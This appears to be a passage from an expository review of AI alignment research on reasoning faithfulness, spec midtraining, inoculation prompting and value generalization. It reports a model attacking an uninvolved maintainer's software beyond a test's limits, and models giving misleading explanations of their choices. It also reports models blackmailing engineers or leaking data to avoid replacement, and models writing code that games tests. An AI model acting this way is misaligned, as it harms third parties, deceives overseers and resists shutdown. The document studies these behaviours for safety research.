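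Researchers can also insert a reason instead of removing one. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that appeared more than 99% of the time, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's own reasoning telling it to leave him out, for either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a mild one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

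| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still included the item | Explanations that admitted the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| | Mild | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| | Mild | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| | Mild | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly affected what the models did. The test was easy in one respect, because the inserted sentence was worded as a decision and leaving one name off a subjective list has no downside. The models' later explanations, typically that the list favoured a diversity of fields, were much less informative. Asking a model why it did something is therefore a poor substitute for reading what it wrote at the time.

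The effect of a sentence also depended on where it was placed. In a case study, Hao and colleagues inserted a sentence about leaving out Lincoln. The model described the omission as the user's wish when the sentence was in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when the sentence was in the chain of thought.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

Most hint tests use questions that a model can answer without any reasoning, and adopting a professor's opinion takes no calculation. But a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word. On a long task with many steps that depend on one another, it may therefore have to write down intermediate results and read them back, in which case the text is part of the computation that produces the answer.

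The main reason for optimism about written reasoning is some evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies for this, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Sydney Von Arx. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that a task's difficulty determines how much causal effect the reasoning has, and tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning and measuring their effect on what follows. Some models also depend on their reasoning for easier questions. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that models trained on the output of stronger reasoning models often changed their first answer after writing out their reasoning, even on commonsense problems.

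Even if a model needs some of its written reasoning to reach an answer, the rest isn't necessarily informative. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine models and found that their internal activity often settled on an answer well before the written reasoning reached it, and that the models then kept writing. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that even when altering a step changes the answer, the model may also be using processes it hasn't written down.

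In a few cases, designers can guarantee that a model's answer depends on what it wrote. In one method that Young describes, the model translates a question into a computer program and a separate system runs it, so the answer has to follow from the program as written. But this works only for questions that someone can express as code, and the translation may reflect a bias that the program doesn't mention.

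A hard task also requires a model to write down only some of what determines its actions. An agent in a large maze of locked chests might need to write out a route and keep count of its keys. It would not need to write out a preference for yellow objects, since a network can apply that preference in a single step, as the maze agents did without language. The text a model writes on a hard task is therefore better evidence of how it intends to do something than of why.

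### A fact that did not change the action

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could break into a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

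In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If that false belief was driving the attack, correcting it should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the full record of the model's work and serves as its memory, much like a language agent's files. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet, and let the model continue. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

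After about four edits adding text, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. But after all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only made preparations.

Mythos 5 therefore understood the words well enough to draw the right conclusion, but did not act on it. This supports one premise of the argument for language agents, that the model can interpret a sentence in a new situation, and counts against another, that its plans will follow that interpretation.

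The summary also described what the model had been doing so far, so the new facts had to outweigh a plan already under way. Text could still change the model's behavior. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs, a large effect given that facts implying the same prohibition had none. Even so, 12% is a high failure rate for such a clear instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits of this kind would usually come directly from the developer or user, not in a summary.

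Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it also showed more signs of suspecting that it was in an alignment test. The gap depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

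Mythos 5's stated reasons also look more like products of the plan than causes of it. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. The most common invalid argument was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have these files too. Another was that a fair exercise must have a solution, so this route had to be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, though the evidence didn't support this. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. In many other runs the reasoning was incomplete, since the models considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

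Written reasons may still be useful for distinguishing models that behave alike. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. When they held back, GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. If these reasons caused the models' behavior, GPT-5.5 would be more likely to attack once the obstacles were gone. Running the same scenarios without the obstacles would test this.

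Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded whatever reasoning let a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported that reasoning. They call their evidence indirect because they had no access to training details. If they are right, training too often gave the same reward for finishing a task by breaking the rules as for finishing it within them, and a model trained this way needs more than accurate facts in its memory.

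## Whether explained values change what language models learn from examples

New facts in Claude Mythos 5's memory changed what it said about the maintainer but not what it did. An explanation might have more effect if it came earlier, while the model was still learning how to behave. Of all learners, language models should also benefit most from explanations. They know what "affordable" means before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way, so they don't have to learn the meaning from confounded examples, as the agent that learned "dax" did.

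Language models' goals can still be ambiguous because several motives usually fit the examples developers use for fine-tuning. Researchers have therefore tested whether a written explanation affects which motive a model learns.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Some developers write a model spec, a document that describes how their model should behave, and then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage before fine-tuning. The researchers generated a large and varied set of documents discussing the behavior the spec describes and the reasons for it, then trained the model to predict their text, as in pretraining.

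Li and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American culture, or for no further reason. They wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

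The model trained on documents about affordability later favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other model gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. Both models had the same fine-tuning data, so the documents must have caused the difference, as the explanations did in the confounded odd-one-out experiment.

Models that had read the documents but never saw the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly. This may seem odd, since the conversations fit both values equally well. But they also show that the assistant has unusual preferences, which makes it more likely that the documents describe this assistant accurately. The formula for combining evidence shows how this could work, using invented numbers for a model that has read about affordability:

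| Assistant's value | Probability after the documents | Fit to the cheese examples | Product | Probability after the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 0.30 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.93 |
| American culture | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.04 |

The documents make affordability a more likely value for the assistant than American culture, and the examples remove most of the remaining probability that it has neither value. The table leaves out an assistant that simply likes these cheeses, which would also fit the examples. A network doesn't literally do this calculation, but the calculation explains why documents and examples could work much better together than separately.

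### Agents that are about to be replaced

Li and colleagues then tried the method on behavior that matters more for safety. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, with no tools or emails. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other models without the documents, using examples that included written reasoning about the spec.

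| Training | Harmful conduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful conduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor spec examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Training on both the documents and the examples worked much better than training on either alone. Training on documents and then on examples without written reasoning also beat training on examples with reasoning. This could help oversight, because developers who don't train a model's chain of thought directly have less reason to worry that training has made it look better than it is.

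The advantage of training with the documents shrank as the researchers added examples. They kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5-32B, training with the documents took about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same result. On Qwen3-32B, it took 60 times fewer examples without reasoning but only 10 times fewer with reasoning. With the most examples, and with reasoning included in them, Qwen3-32B did almost no harm in the tests whether or not it was also trained on the documents. The tests may have become too easy to show a remaining difference, or enough reasoned examples may make the documents unnecessary. Each point in this comparison came from a single training run.

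The format of these tests was new to the models, but the spec had dealt directly with their subject, self-preservation. The tests also measured behavior, and a model could avoid harming anyone either because it had accepted the spec's reasons or because it had become reluctant to take any drastic action. The cheese experiment distinguishes between motives more clearly, although its stakes are much lower.

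To find out whether the reasons in a spec matter, Li and colleagues compared three specs built around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided each rule into many narrower ones. Both longer specs reduced harmful conduct, so some of the benefit of explaining a rule may come from simply saying more about it.

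Explanations had a clearer advantage against one kind of bad reasoning, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. The rates of this reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B were 20% and 6% with the bare rules, 12% and 2% with more specific rules, and 2% and 0% with explanations. This may be because a rule's wording can allow a harmful reading that an explanation of its purpose rules out.

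De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that the training lowered the models' scores on difficult science questions, an effect the original experiments didn't measure. They attribute the loss to fine-tuning Qwen on text written by a different model, Claude. Mixing in ordinary questions that Qwen had answered itself recovered most of the lost ability while keeping harmful conduct low. Using another Claude model's answers to the same questions didn't help.

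### Examples that include the reasons

Anthropic has used explanations in training its models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe what they tried after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so a model acting as an agent with tools fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves.

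They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, keeping only responses in which the assistant behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. In these new responses, the assistant still behaved well but more often explained its actions by referring to its values. The table gives the average rate of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

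| Training data | Amount | Harmful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row shows the most impressive result. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the model never practises resisting temptation itself. It still did as well on the tests as a model trained on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and it did better on a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios similar to the tests had mostly improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's test results. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude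 Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

How much of this is due to the reasons themselves is harder to determine. The most important step in producing the advice responses was a final rewrite, in which Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document about Claude's values. Without this rewrite, the rate of harmful conduct was 19%. But a rewrite can improve the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanation. The comparison between 15% and 3% better isolates that effect, because the assistant avoided the harmful action in both sets of examples.

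Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In their best experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail. The stories could narrate a character's thoughts, showing why it acted as it did. The models learned the same information more easily from documents than from question-and-answer conversations. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model harmless.

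Even so, the models hadn't fully applied the explanations to themselves. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this. In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 did more harm when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model may therefore learn an explanation as a fact about a particular character, so that its conduct depends on whether it is acting as that character.

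Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. By May 2026, when they wrote this, Anthropic had applied the methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so Claude Mythos 5 probably had some training of this kind before the incident in July.

### A sentence that explains nothing

Adding an explanation also changes the examples in other ways, so de la Fuente and Conmy studied a much simpler behaviour. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on maths solutions that always had the final answer in a box. They wanted the model to box its answers to every kind of question, including requests for gift ideas.

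| Added to each training answer | Boxed answers to questions outside maths |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| A remark that the question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |

The sentence about boxes almost completely determined whether the habit applied only to maths or to everything. But a sentence unrelated to boxes produced more than half of the effect, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. In the odd-one-out experiments, by contrast, predicting random sentences didn't help at all.

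The relevant sentence probably works because the model learns to write that it always boxes its answers, then continues consistently with what it has just written. The boxing rate stayed just as high when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training loss. This is closer to the model reading back a written goal as it works than to a deeper change in what it values.

In a richer test, the researchers trained models to consider animal suffering when giving advice. One set of training answers justified the advice by citing the animals' welfare. The other gave the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on the first set later showed more concern for animals in new situations, so the content of the reasons did matter here. But the judge scored expressed concern, and only the first set contained much of it, which makes the result less surprising.

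### Explaining an unwanted trait away

An explanation can also keep a model from learning an unwanted trait that its training examples show. In October 2025, two groups independently published a method for this called inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction to show the trait to the training examples, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits and used them on other topics. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Spanish and capitals always appeared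 together in the training answers, as yellow and diagonal did in the maze, and the added instruction determined which of them the model learned as a habit.

They propose that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards each training response with a strength roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that response. If the model initially gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001, then 1 − p is 0.999. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, 1 − p falls to 0.1, and the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising and training continues to reinforce them.

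The formula for combining evidence gives the same result. A model told to speak Spanish will do so whether or not Spanish is its default, so its Spanish answers are not evidence about its default.

Several experiments support this account. After Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The equivalent instruction for Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, was less effective. They also trained models on narrow data, such as insecure code, that tends to make models malicious in general. An instruction saying that the assistant was malicious and evil greatly reduced this general malice on three datasets, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking instruction that didn't describe the bad behaviour didn't reduce the malice.

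The other group's paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested four kinds of flawed training data. One contained a shortcut much like those that game-playing agents learn. A model had to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, and every training review that mentioned ambience had a rating of 3 or 4, while all the others had lower ratings. The test reversed this pattern. Models trained with an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience did much better in the test than models trained without it, and the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named a different feature, such as food, did much worse.

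In another test, the training data consisted entirely of programs written to pass one visible check without solving the problem. When the training instructions explicitly asked for such programs, the models later cheated less and wrote more correct programs. The method also reduced flattery and abusive language.

If the proposed mechanism is right, instructions that bring out a trait more strongly before training should protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four comparisons, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training. This doesn't refute the mechanism, since an instruction could make cheating more likely without making it common enough to observe, but nobody has fully explained the result.

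Neither method removes the unwanted trait completely. Tan and colleagues call its persistence after training leakage, which differs from leakage in a concept bottleneck. Their inoculated models occasionally gave malicious answers, more often when the prompt mentioned code. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against using Spanish also made it use capitals less. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to behave badly on request after inoculation. The protection may also weaken with longer training.

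Small changes in wording can also matter. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Like the people who deleted the opponent from Pong, designers also have to know about an unwanted trait before they can describe it.

### When 2% of the examples disagree

In the experiments on explained values, the examples either supported the explanation or were compatible with it. Real training data contain mistakes, and some examples will support a motive the designers don't want. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how much the examples can conflict with an explanation before the explanation loses its effect.

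The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. The model could follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and by how little work they have had, or it could choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives led to different choices.

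| Documents the model read | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that match the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The first two rows confirm the cheese result with a much larger model and a properly deconfounded test. But 164 examples favouring profit outweighed 190 million tokens of documents and related text about the charter. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had a similarly large effect, although those exceptions supported the intended goal.

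An ideal learner might also switch from the charter to profit here. Suppose that someone who follows the charter would choose the cheapest crew by mistake in 5% of the cases where the two goals conflict, while a profit-seeker would always choose it. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds of profit over the charter by about 20, and two examples multiply them by about 400. All 164 conflicting examples favored profit. The result therefore shows that the documents didn't lead the model to treat these examples as errors, which designers with imperfect data would need, but it doesn't show that the model failed to learn from the documents.

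Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change in its behavior. The copy that now chose the cheapest crew could still recite the charter, and its answers still favored following rules over making a profit.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about. The examples in this experiment demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 19% of the time without the documents and 53% of the time with them. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 26% and 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, models used the rules that the examples had not demonstrated less after fine-tuning than before.

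The effect of the documents also depends on the training method. With ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous cases, documents about the charter made another model, Gemma 4 26B, 34 percentage points more likely to follow it. With reinforcement learning on the same kind of cases and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and the model usually chose the cheapest crew. Both strategies earned the same reward, so reinforcement learning may have favoured finding the lowest price because it is easier than applying the charter's rules in order. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, and sometimes quoted it, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

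Most of these results come from single training runs in one invented setting, and the researchers used public methods and expect AI companies to have better ones. Still, the results weaken the case for relying on explanations to make up for errors in the examples.

### Stories about AIs that behave well or badly

Further training can also weaken what a model learned from documents, even if none of it contradicts them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions. (The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers, so the original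 difference is weak evidence of which format is better.) De la Fuente and Conmy likewise found that ordinary fine-tuning could erase what models had learned from the impermanence spec, though models trained on the documents first retained the behaviour better.

The largest test of this kind is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs choose a good action over a bad one. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about AIs that choose the bad action, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three extensively in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

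On multiple-choice questions similar to the stories, the copy that had read about good AIs gave the best answers and the one that had read about bad AIs gave the worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook. In more realistic conversations, the two copies that had read stories mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read none. On one test of concern for people's welfare, the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that stories of either kind may make a model more alert to questions of alignment, which would help it learn from later training.

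This may look like a failed replication of model spec midtraining, but the experiments tested different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discuss the model's own spec and the reasons for it | Discuss Claude's constitution and tell stories about AIs that follow it | Describe AIs that choose good or bad actions |
| Later training | Examples that follow the spec | General chat data, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
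| Result in agent tests | Large improvement | Large improvement that lasted | No significant average difference |

OpenAI's stories explained why an AI had avoided the alternative, but those reasons concerned a fictional character's choice, and the model was not then trained on examples that the reasons could explain. The closest comparison in Li and colleagues' work is therefore the model that read documents but had no examples, which also did much worse than the model given both. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to measure the effect of the stories alone, and lists knowledge of a model's spec among the things still to try.

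The comparison with Anthropic's stories is closer, and here the results differ. Both companies used fiction about well-behaved AIs and tested whether its effect survived reinforcement learning. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless conduct, which may have reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The results agree on blackmail, where OpenAI's model also behaved better after stories about good AIs than after stories about bad ones. An experiment that tested each company's documents with each kind of reinforcement learning, using the same model, could show whether the documents or the later training explains the different results.

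### Which values spread to which others

Designers who write a spec also need to know what else a model will learn from it. Training for one value can change seemingly unrelated behavior. For example, training for empathy can make a model more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, where they try to predict such effects before training.

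They extracted 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They repeated this with four base models and two training methods. Each trained model then faced scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. If a is how well the model followed a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is how well it followed that value afterwards, the effect is

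(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

For example, if training for honesty raised a model's fairness score from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect would be 0.5, because training would have closed half of the gap between 0.6 and 1.

The researchers compared several ways of predicting these effects. The simplest measured how similar the written descriptions of two values were, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. The best methods compared the model's internal activity for responses that supported a value with its activity for responses that opposed it, then measured how similar these differences were for two values. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

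A list of values can therefore seem coherent to the people who wrote it but not be coherent for the model. Liu and colleagues tested this by training 64 models on six values each. They then added a message to each conversation, written as if the model had already acted against its values, and measured how often the model returned to them. Models returned to their values more often when the six values were more similar in the model's internal activity (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't significantly predict how often models returned to them.

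These models learned from examples and preferences rather than documents that explained the values, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would make the effects easier to predict. It does give designers a way to check a draft spec before they train a model on it, but only for effects on values they have thought to list, and nobody had listed the proxy goals in CoinRun and Pong.
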